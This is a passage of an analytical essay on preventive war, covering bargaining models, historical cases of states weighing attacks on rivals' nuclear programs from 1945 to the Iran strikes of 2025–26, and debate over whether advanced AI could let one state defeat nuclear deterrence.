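The costs of war begin to deter B when they are so high that B would rather give up the whole prize than fight for it, as they could be if A had nuclear weapons. Neither Fearon nor Powell extends the model this way, so the numbers here are only an illustration. If *d* is 0.65, war now is worth (0.6 − 0.65)/0.1 = −0.5. The inequality above no longer applies, because it assumes that B would rather fight than accept nothing. Waiting is worth at least 1, since B can take the whole prize today and concede it afterwards, so B does not attack.

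This result depends on the assumption that, in the worst peace, B loses the prize but is otherwise left alone. Suppose instead that B expects A to use its new strength to overthrow B's government or occupy its territory, and values that outcome at −0.3 a period. Waiting is then worth 1 − 0.9 × 0.3/0.1 = −1.7. This assumes B submits after the shift, which is worth −3, because fighting then, with a 30 per cent chance of winning, would be worth −3.5. Attacking now is worth −0.5, so it is B's least bad choice.

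The threat of retaliation may therefore fail to deter a state that believes its survival is at stake. But a state whose nuclear forces would still work after the shift has little reason to expect such treatment, because it could threaten devastating retaliation. The −0.3 makes sense only if the new capability would take away B's ability to retaliate, or if B's leaders believe it would.

B would also have to be fairly sure that the worse outcome was coming. If B expects either −0.3 or a peace in which it gets nothing but survives, it should attack only if it puts the chance of −0.3 above 56 per cent. A rival of the United States may not be that confident, because Patell and Guest set out three conditions for such a threat, and all three would have to hold. If the rival thinks each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 51 per cent, and waiting is slightly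 better. Patell and Guest add that the rival may expect the advantage to be temporary. With these numbers, if B recovered fully afterwards, the bad treatment would have to last at least eight periods to justify an attack.

In Fearon's model, the rising state's motives never change. Patell and Guest think a very large shift in power would make even that assumption doubtful. A government that behaves well while others can resist it may behave differently when they cannot, and its leaders may be replaced by people with other aims. This problem, which Patell and Guest call "type shift", makes the rising state's promises harder to believe, though states have several ways of trying to make promises believable.

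Powell described another cause of war that requires no shift in power. If two states must arm forever to deter each other, one may prefer to fight a single war and then stop paying for deterrence. For very patient states, this can happen when war would destroy a smaller share of their resources than they spend on guarding against each other. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship.

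### What the model leaves out

The simple model has one permanent shift in power, which both sides foresee, but a real state may expect to recover. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that Britain appeased Germany in the 1930s because it expected to recover. British leaders believed that the balance of power already favored Germany by 1936 and that rearmament would reverse it by the end of the decade. They wanted to delay a war that they did not think concessions would prevent. A state in that position has a reason to postpone war, whereas a preventive motive is a reason to fight sooner.

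B may also be unsure whether the shift will come. If war would do little damage (*d* = 0.1) and B's chance of winning may fall from 60 to 30 per cent, then in the model B should attack when it thinks the fall is more than about 19 per cent likely. In the example with retaliation, the threshold is 56 per cent. Uncertainty therefore restrains a state much more when war would be ruinous, because the state then starts with a much stronger preference for peace.

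States are not single actors either, and Powell showed how much this can matter. Suppose a state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the prize. If it were a single actor, it would settle for 54 per cent of the prize. But if the faction in power gets 80 per cent of the state's share while in office and only 20 per cent if it loses office, and victory would raise its chance of staying in office from 50 to 90 per cent, it will insist on about 80 per cent of the prize. The other state would rather fight than give up more than 64 per cent, so the two go to war even though a settlement could leave both countries, taken as a whole, better off.

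A rising state has some control over the shift in power. It can choose whether to build the weapon that would cause the shift, and whether to do so in secret. It can also share some of its gains. In European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, and Fearon interpreted this custom of "compensation" as a way to remove the motive for preventive war.

Even with these additions, the theory can't predict individual wars. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon concluded that fear of Russia's growth made German leaders much more willing to risk a war in 1914, but that it is hard to argue that this fear alone produced the war. At the start of the crisis, they seem to have hoped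 that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

### Declining powers that do not fight

Historians and political scientists disagree about how often preventive motives lead to war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, could think of no case in which the preventive motive was enough on its own, and he prefers to treat it as one cause among several. Levy's view is easier to defend, since Germany in 1914 had other reasons to fight and many declining states have not fought at all. Britain, for example, let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century.

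Levy expects the motive to be strongest when the shift is large, fast and permanent, which fits the model well. He adds that leaders seldom know how far a rival will rise, so they may take a rapid rise as a sign of a large one. A rapid rise also leaves them less time to find allies, rearm or reach an understanding.

Those alternatives are missing from the model, where B can only fight or wait, and they are not always good. Levy suggested in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) that great powers hesitate to rely on allies for their long-term security because alliances tend to be short-lived and do not remove the source of the threat. Rebuilding a country's industry takes years, so it suits a state in no immediate danger. Israel had few such options in 1956. After Egypt bought many Czech arms, Israeli leaders failed to get enough weapons from France or the United States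 to feel safe, and they already thought another war with Egypt was inevitable.

A state's decision to attack also depends on its chance of winning now. Levy uses this to explain why weaker states rarely start preventive wars, even though they may have the most to fear from further decline. A state with an enormous lead also has little reason to attack, because a small rival's growth does not yet threaten it. The motive should therefore be strongest in a state that is ahead but can see its lead disappearing. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is an exception. Japan was the weaker side, but its leaders expected to fall further behind and thought all their options were bad.

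In experiments, people often take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Levy thinks leaders facing decline may do the same, which may help explain such gambles. Political incentives often favor waiting, because a leader who starts a war must soon answer for it, while the harm from waiting may fall on a successor. Levy finds it plausible that this restrains elected leaders more than others, though he rejects the claim that democracies never fight preventive wars. In the model, a leader who cares mainly about the next election has a low *f*, which favors waiting.

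Some historians object that the theory is too narrow because it is only about military power. In a reply to Levy, Paul Schroeder argued that states have also fought preventive wars because the international order was breaking down, and that they fought to restore it rather than to crush a rival. Levy answered that this definition is so broad that it puts too many different things under one name. Concern for order can also discourage an attack. Scott Silverstone, writing alongside them, found that when Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, British leaders rejected military action partly because they feared it would not solve their security problem and would leave an unstable order that people saw as illegitimate.

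These arguments are hard to settle with statistics. The usual measures of power count soldiers, industrial output and population, all of which change gradually. But several of the shifts that alarmed leaders were sudden, such as those expected from the Trans-Siberian Railway, which would let Russia send more troops to East Asia, Egypt's purchase of Czech arms, and Iraq's nuclear program. A study that uses only the gradual measures would miss the sudden shifts that, according to Fearon and Powell, should be the most dangerous.

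Levy also points out that scholars have paid much more attention to declining states than to rising ones. In theory, a state that is growing stronger should avoid provoking its rivals until it is safe. In 1914, Russia expected to be much stronger by 1917, when its army reforms and new railways would be complete, but it confronted Germany instead of waiting. Levy leaves open whether the two governments misjudged the balance, looked at different parts of it, or gave more weight to politics at home.

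## What states did when a rival was about to gain nuclear weapons

Japan attacked the United States in 1941 for much the reason the model of preventive war gives, although its leaders feared a navy rather than a nuclear weapon. In July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the US fleet by about 70 per cent. Japan's fleet was about 70 per cent as strong as the American one in late 1941, and Japanese planners calculated that this ratio would fall to 50 per cent by 1943 and 30 per cent by 1944. The United States also cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from the Americans and had roughly two years' supply in storage.

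The United States wanted Japan to withdraw its troops from China. In November 1941, Prime Minister Tojo told an imperial conference that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it waited. Few of his colleagues expected to defeat the United States outright. Japan's leaders hoped to seize the oil of Southeast Asia and hold out until the Americans lost patience, but the attack on Pearl Harbor made that much less likely.

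States that have considered attacking a nuclear program have rarely been in Japan's position. Most were stronger than the target, and many decided not to attack.

### The American monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and American leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should use this period to force the Soviet Union into a system of international control, such as the American Baruch Plan of 1946, and threaten war if the Soviets refused. He thought Soviet leaders would probably give in. When a BBC interviewer raised the matter in 1959, Russell said it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war and that he did not repent of it.

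Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told the American ambassador in 1948 that the West should order the Soviet army out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to destroy Soviet cities if it stayed. After his death, *Life* magazine quoted the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped found game theory, as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" In September 1950 the US Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week" if ordered to.

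In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg found that support for preventive war was surprisingly common in the early nuclear age, both inside and outside the government. But the military case for it was poor. In mid-1948 the United States had about fifty bombs, none of them assembled, and about thirty bombers that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of senior officers estimated that a planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not defeat the Soviet Union or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

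American intelligence also overestimated how long the U.S. nuclear monopoly would last. The CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, and it repeated that estimate on September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test. A president who relied on that estimate and planned to attack in the last year of the monopoly would have waited too long.

In April 1950, US officials led by Paul Nitze considered preventive war against the Soviet Union in NSC-68, a secret policy paper. They expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 bombs by 1954, enough to do terrible damage in a surprise attack. They still advised against a preventive war, partly because they thought bombing alone would not make the Soviet government surrender and its forces could go on to dominate most of Europe and Asia. They also thought that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and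 that responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive". But if a Soviet attack was coming, they wanted the United States to preempt it by hitting first if it could.

By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft to deliver them. Trachtenberg argues that the changing balance affected American policy even though the United States never launched a preventive war. American leaders were cautious early in the Korean War, when they felt unready for a larger war. By 1953, after a huge military buildup, they were more willing to threaten escalation.

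President Eisenhower took preventive war more seriously in private than in public. In a 1953 letter about the cost of deterrence, he wondered whether the country might have a duty to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". The next year, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the government consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this was contrary to the nation's founding principles.

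By mid-1954 the United States had well over a thousand nuclear weapons, several times the Soviet number, and few Soviet bombers could reach America. Eisenhower's objection to preventive war was about what would come afterwards. "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" he asked a group of officers that June. He described a ruined area from the Elbe to Vladivostok with no government and no communications. By early 1955 his administration's basic security policy explicitly rejected preventive war.

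### China, 1963–64 and 1969

President Kennedy feared that a Chinese nuclear test would endanger the American position in Asia, and one of his advisers recalled that Kennedy saw such a test as likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. CIA analysts warned that other countries might follow China's example. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to show that officials made plans for an attack, though Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed the discussions of one as mere talk.

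In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to put pressure on China, from propaganda and blockades to air strikes and a single tactical nuclear weapon. That September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid on China's nuclear sites, using American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly that far inland without the Chinese shooting down their planes. In December the chiefs completed a plan to bomb the sites with conventional weapons. The plan needed many flights, which is probably why they suggested looking into a nuclear attack on the same sites.

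The Americans did not know enough about their targets. They had photographs from U-2 spy planes and the new Corona satellites, but analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium and mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They thought the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was far from finished, but in January 1964 it produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium, which was used in the bomb. A raid on Baotou alone, which planners thought a sabotage team might manage, would have left the Lanzhou plant intact. In August 1964 the analysts concluded that China would not test a bomb until after the end of the year, but it did so on October 16.

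Kennedy wanted the Soviet Union to join in action against China's nuclear program, or at least to consent to it. Burr and Richelson report that the Soviets repeatedly rebuffed him. In July 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Kennedy's envoy that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained".

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could strike China and China could not strike back at American territory. In April 1964 he estimated that an attack would delay a Chinese bomb by perhaps four or five years. China would then probably rebuild underground with stronger air defenses, and in the meantime it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. George Rathjens, an arms control official, later objected that Johnson had underestimated the danger, because losing two or three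 major cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China.

On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that it was better to let China test a nuclear weapon than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and Johnson agreed. The election was seven weeks away, and he was running as the candidate of peace. Ten days later, Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador again, and the ambassador replied that Chinese nuclear weapons did not matter to either the United States or the Soviet Union. China did not use the protection of the bomb to attack its neighbors, as Kennedy had feared it would, and Burr and Richelson doubt that many people would now dispute the decision.

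In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. China had already tested a hydrogen bomb, though it had few means of delivering one. The Americans gave no encouragement, and in September the Soviet premier met his Chinese counterpart at Beijing's airport and opened the way to border talks. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann's survey of such cases, concludes that the Soviet Union seriously contemplated an attack, but Burr and Richelson leave open whether it meant to carry one out. A threat would have been useful to Soviet leaders either way, because it put pressure on China to negotiate.

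### Osirak

After Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor in June 1981, Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Iraq would otherwise have built several bombs and brought about another Holocaust. Saddam Hussein had given him reason to worry in 1975, when he publicly called the purchase of the reactor from France a first step toward an Arab atomic weapon.

Iraq's Osirak reactor was poorly suited to making a bomb. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), compared estimates of how much plutonium it could have produced in a year. The CIA estimated about 1 kilogram, Iraq 2, France 4 and Israel 8. At those rates, Iraq would have needed between eight months and five years to produce the 5 kilograms or so that even a sophisticated bomb requires. It would also have had to hide the work from French technicians at the site and from International Atomic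 Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors. Diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods, and the extra fuel consumed would have alerted France, which supplied it.

After the raid, Saddam freed Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while its scientists worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. The State Department's intelligence branch had warned in a classified assessment that the raid might have done more harm than good, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021).

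Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Reiter, however, writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. If so, the raid enlarged an existing program. Reiter's source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom several people with knowledge of the program have accused of exaggeration or worse.

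The best argument for the raid is that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The analyst Jeremy Tamsett credits the raid with this, because enriching uranium proved so hard. Reiter replies that inspectors would probably have stopped Iraq from using Osirak's plutonium, and that Iraqi scientists had not solved other bomb design problems by 1991.

The growth figures do not prove that Israel's 1981 strike caused Iraq to expand its nuclear program, because Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s and might have expanded it anyway. But by one estimate the secret program would have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995. It ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait, lost the war and had to accept much more intrusive inspections, none of which Israel could have counted on in 1981.

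### North Korea and Syria

In the spring of 1994, North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon, enough to yield plutonium for perhaps five bombs. Inspectors had already found signs that it was hiding earlier plutonium production. The United States knew where the rods were and had a plan to bomb the site. William Perry, then secretary of defense, later said that the United States had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the program.

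But North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces near the border, many within range of Seoul. American commanders estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first ninety days. General Gary Luck, who commanded US forces in South Korea, warned that if the Americans tried to "pull an Osirak", the North Koreans would "be coming south". In June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and helped arrange a freeze, which the two governments turned into the Agreed Framework in October. The agreement stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years. It collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

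In 2007 Israel showed American officials photographs of a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American intelligence agencies were confident that it was a reactor, but much less sure that Syria had a weapons program, since they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. According to Fuhrmann, Bush wrote in his memoir that the air force could have destroyed the target easily. He refused because he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a country without warning or public justification.

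Israel itself bombed the reactor that September and did not admit it for more than ten years. Its silence made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. Syria bulldozed the site, few governments complained, and nobody rebuilt the reactor. Israel and the United States had much the same evidence, and the United States had far more military power, but Israel had fought several wars against Syria and would have had a nuclear-armed enemy on its border.

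### Iran

Iran's leaders learned from Osirak and divided their program among several sites, including an enrichment plant, Fordow, built inside a mountain. The first major attack on the program was Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It made centrifuges at the Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds and destroyed about 1,000 of them in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

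In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. President Donald Trump withdrew from that agreement in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which needs little further work to reach the 90 per cent or so that weapons designers prefer. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this material on June 13, 2025, the day Israel attacked. With further enrichment that would be enough for about ten bombs. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel's leaders argued that Iran could soon build one and that waiting was too dangerous.

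Israeli leaders had held that view for years, but acting on it had recently become less risky. In 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed partly to deter an Israeli attack, and damaged Iran's air defenses. When Israel attacked in June 2025, Iran retaliated with more than 500 ballistic missiles that killed about thirty people in Israel, far less harm than many Israelis had feared. The United States joined the attack on June 22 with bombs designed to reach deeply buried targets.

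The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Early American estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months, in a leaked intelligence assessment, to about two years, according to the Pentagon. In October 2026, Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) noted that nuclear sites had been attacked again in the war that began on February 28.

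By November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Iran had told the IAEA about the Isfahan enrichment plant in 2025 but had not let anyone inspect it. The agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). In October, EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reported that the agency also could not establish how much of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was left, or where it was. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", while Iran cited security concerns.

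It is too early to say whether Iran will follow Iraq's path after 1981. The attacks on Iran did much more damage than the one on Osirak, and Iran's enemies have shown that they will strike more than once. But the attacks also deprived them of much of the information they would need to judge whether another strike is necessary. If they have to assume the worst about a missing stockpile, they may have a stronger motive for a preventive attack than they did when inspectors could measure it.

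### Which programs states attack

Attacks on nuclear facilities have been more common than the famous cases suggest. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen between 1941 and 2007, most of them during wars. From 1942 to 1944, Allied commandos, bombers and saboteurs attacked a heavy water plant in Norway and its output to slow Germany's atomic research. Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power plant in the 1980s. Other governments planned attacks but gave them up. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African plant, and the Americans declined.

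*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) uses statistics to test what set apart the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider it when they had fought the other state before, when that state was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. Israel attacked Iraq's reactor but left Algeria's alone. Algeria may have wanted the bomb and had no diplomatic relations with Israel, but the two had never fought a major war.

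Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. They concluded that a state will accept serious consequences if it feels threatened enough. This is hard to reconcile with North Korea in 1994 or Bush's decision on Syria, where the expected consequences seem to have mattered a great deal. The states most able to retaliate may also be the most threatening, so that the two effects partly cancel out in the averages. The measures are also crude, and there have been few attacks. In 2020, another team reran the published analysis with the original data and code and got the same result for past violent conflict. This confirms the calculations but does not show that the pattern holds outside these cases.

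The relative strength of the two sides may also matter. *Unfair Fights*, a study based on bargaining models of war, finds that preventive conflict is more likely when the declining state starts out much stronger, and that the point at which a rising state nears equality is not especially dangerous. Israel and Iraq fit this finding well, but Japan in 1941 does not. The finding also contrasts with Levy's view that a state with an enormous lead has little reason to attack. Nuclear weapons may explain the difference, because even a few can make an otherwise weak state very dangerous.

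Attacks on nuclear programs usually caused little delay. Across 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007, those in peacetime delayed the target's program modestly, while those in wartime often missed because of operational failures or poor intelligence. The attacks that did cause a delay came well before the target was close to a bomb, when an attacker has the weakest case in international law.

### Why states held back

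One could conclude from this record that the temptation to attack is weak. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not go to war to keep it. Kennedy was more alarmed by China than almost anyone around him, but he never ordered an attack. The Soviet Union, India and several others also decided against attacking. Israel carried out two peacetime raids before 2025, and neither led to a war. Eisenhower is the strongest example of restraint, because he rejected preventive war when the United States was better placed to win one than it had been under Truman.

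But most of these decisions depended on circumstances. In the late 1940s the United States had too few bombs to defeat the Soviet Union and could not protect Western Europe. Even in 1954 Eisenhower had to expect the Soviet army and some bombers to survive an attack. In 1964 the Americans thought they could live with a Chinese bomb, had an unreliable list of targets and could not get Soviet consent to an attack. North Korea could have devastated Seoul in retaliation. Israel attacked in Iraq and Syria, where the target was a single exposed building and the government could do little in return.

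Iran offers the clearest comparison, because the same governments faced the same program for more than twenty years. They used sabotage, sanctions and negotiation while a war looked very dangerous, and bombed once it looked less so. Iran's program was also more advanced by 2025, so the reduced danger was not the only change. Still, the record better supports the view that restraint depended on conditions than the view that the temptation to strike is weak. Moral objections and the judgment of individual leaders also mattered, and they are harder to predict than military strength.

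No state that considered an attack expected its rival's first bombs to take away its own ability to retaliate. The United States could still have destroyed China after 1964, and Israel had nuclear weapons by 1981. The Soviet Union in 1945 came closer to facing a rival with an overwhelming weapon. Stalin's spies had told him about the American project before the first test. Two weeks after Hiroshima he set up a committee to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible, and he kept a large army within reach of Western Europe. He had no practical way to attack the American plants in Tennessee and Washington State, and because the American arsenal was small, he had several years to catch up. His restraint is a poor guide to what a government would do if it could attack its rival's program and thought it had only months.

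## Whether advanced AI could give one state a decisive advantage

No state has ever tried to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a single attack. Some writers think that advanced AI could make such an attack possible, and that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. Their critics, many of them scholars of war, think nuclear deterrence would survive even a large lead in AI.

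### The case for a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He compared how long it might take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence with how far apart the leading projects are likely to be. If the transition takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together. If it takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before any other project has begun it, even if the leader is only a few months ahead. It could then use its superintelligence to stop the others.

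Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this idea to war in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. To show what a technological lead can do, he points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 lives and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 lives and more than 3,000 tanks.

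If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 to 30 years at the old pace, about as large as the US-led coalition's lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could be enough if AI improves very quickly, because the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down a rival's forces by hacking alone. He also expects economies to grow by tens of per cent a year once robots can do physical work. If one of two equal economies grew by 30 per cent a year and the other by 3, the first would be about ten times as large after a decade. The leader could then afford far more weapons than any rival, such as thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, in his example.

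In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in any conflict short of nuclear war, for instance with a cyberattack that suddenly destroyed their critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation, leaving its rivals at its mercy. Only a strategic monopoly would be decisive against a nuclear power.

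To prevent retaliation, a state would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons, keep the order to fire from reaching them, or intercept them in flight. AI could help with all three. It could combine faint signals from sonar, satellites and underwater drones to track submarines. It could search satellite images for the trucks that carry mobile missiles. The United States already has more data for this search than its analysts can study. AI could also find weaknesses in the rival's command networks and help interceptors distinguish warheads from decoys.

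Most of these ideas are old, and cost has been a major obstacle. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles will win the competition. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, think-tank researcher Pimpale (2026) argues that AI could reverse this ratio by doing most of the design work and paperwork that make military equipment expensive. Pimpale thinks costs could fall tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. The leading state could then afford a dense network of radar satellites to look for submarines and mobile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

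The figures Pimpale cites do not by themselves support a tenfold fall in costs. At two American rocket companies, research and administration make up between 49 and 69 per cent of spending, and production makes up the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require production costs to drop by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale thinks parts could become much cheaper too, since an instrument that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost more than $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. Even then, the $10 million interceptor would only come down to the price of the missile, though that might be enough for a state that had already destroyed most of the missiles on the ground.

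### What a superintelligence could not do

James Fearon replies to arguments like these in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He objects that if AI can have any power we imagine, the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere, because nobody could trust even their own government with the result. He therefore asks what a superintelligence could not do.

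An advanced AI would still have to obey the laws of physics. It could not predict which route a general will take if the general decides by tossing a coin in private, or whether two countries will be at war in two years, because that depends on too many details that nobody can observe. If it designed a brilliant weapon, people who disagree about budgets, factories and training would still have to make thousands of decisions before an army could use the weapon.

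In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) makes a similar point about Germany's conquest of France in 1940. The German plan would have failed if French and British generals had realized sooner where the main attack was coming. A superhuman planner might have found a better plan, but it would still have been a gamble.

To carry out a disarming nuclear strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. If the attack had 1,000 steps that all had to work, and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, it would have a 37 per cent chance of success. At 99.99 per cent, the chance would be 90 per cent. The attacker would need a great many realistic tests to find out how reliable the steps were, and nobody can rehearse the destruction of another country's nuclear forces.

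This calculation is too pessimistic about the attacker's chances in one way, because an attacker can aim several weapons at each target, so few steps are indispensable. But it also assumes that failures are independent. If the rival's decoys have fooled the system that picks the targets, extra weapons will hit more decoys.

Cyberattacks are also hard to test. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discuss why in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026). Testing an attack on a rival's real command network could look like the start of a nuclear strike, and a simulated network is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real one, which is closely guarded. Even a successful cyberattack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a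 letter from the prime minister that may tell the crew to retaliate if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch its missiles if its leaders were dead.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, doubts that better sensors and computers will ever make a rival's forces fully visible. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that, in the first quarter of the 21st century, it would become possible to see anything moving on the earth's surface. That period has ended, and no military can do this. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), explains why he thinks such predictions keep failing. Sensor data may be faulty or planted by the enemy, and an analyst cannot tell from the data alone which of it is false. Combining the data also becomes much harder as more of it arrives.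 If sensors pick up 100 objects and each could be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a million trillion trillion possible combinations. Geist argues that in the worst case no method, even one that avoids checking every combination, would be fast enough to be useful in a war.

Lin points out that real battlefields may rarely present the worst case, and that an approximate answer may need far less computing. Such an answer would help greatly in an ordinary battle but much less in a disarming strike, where a few missed launchers could destroy several cities.

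### How many warheads would survive

Suppose a first strike destroys most of a rival's warheads and missile defenses stop 80 per cent of the rest. This table shows how many warheads would get through on average:

| Warheads before the attack | 90% destroyed | 95% destroyed | 99% destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 600 | 12 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1,700 | 34 | 17 | 3.4 |

The three arsenals are close to recent estimates for North Korea, for China and for Russia's deployed long-range weapons. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of 600 warheads would leave 30, and about six would reach their targets. The defenses would need a success rate of more than 99.6 per cent against each warhead to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 30. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think most leaders would not attack without near certainty, which they do not expect AI to provide.

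The averages also don't show how unevenly weapons survive, because a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. If six submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one survives.

Some strategists do not accept that six warheads deter as well as 600. US policy has long favored "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader convinced that nuclear war was coming might strike first to limit the damage. That is a much weaker reason to start a war that nobody else was about to start, since the attacker would lose cities it could have kept.

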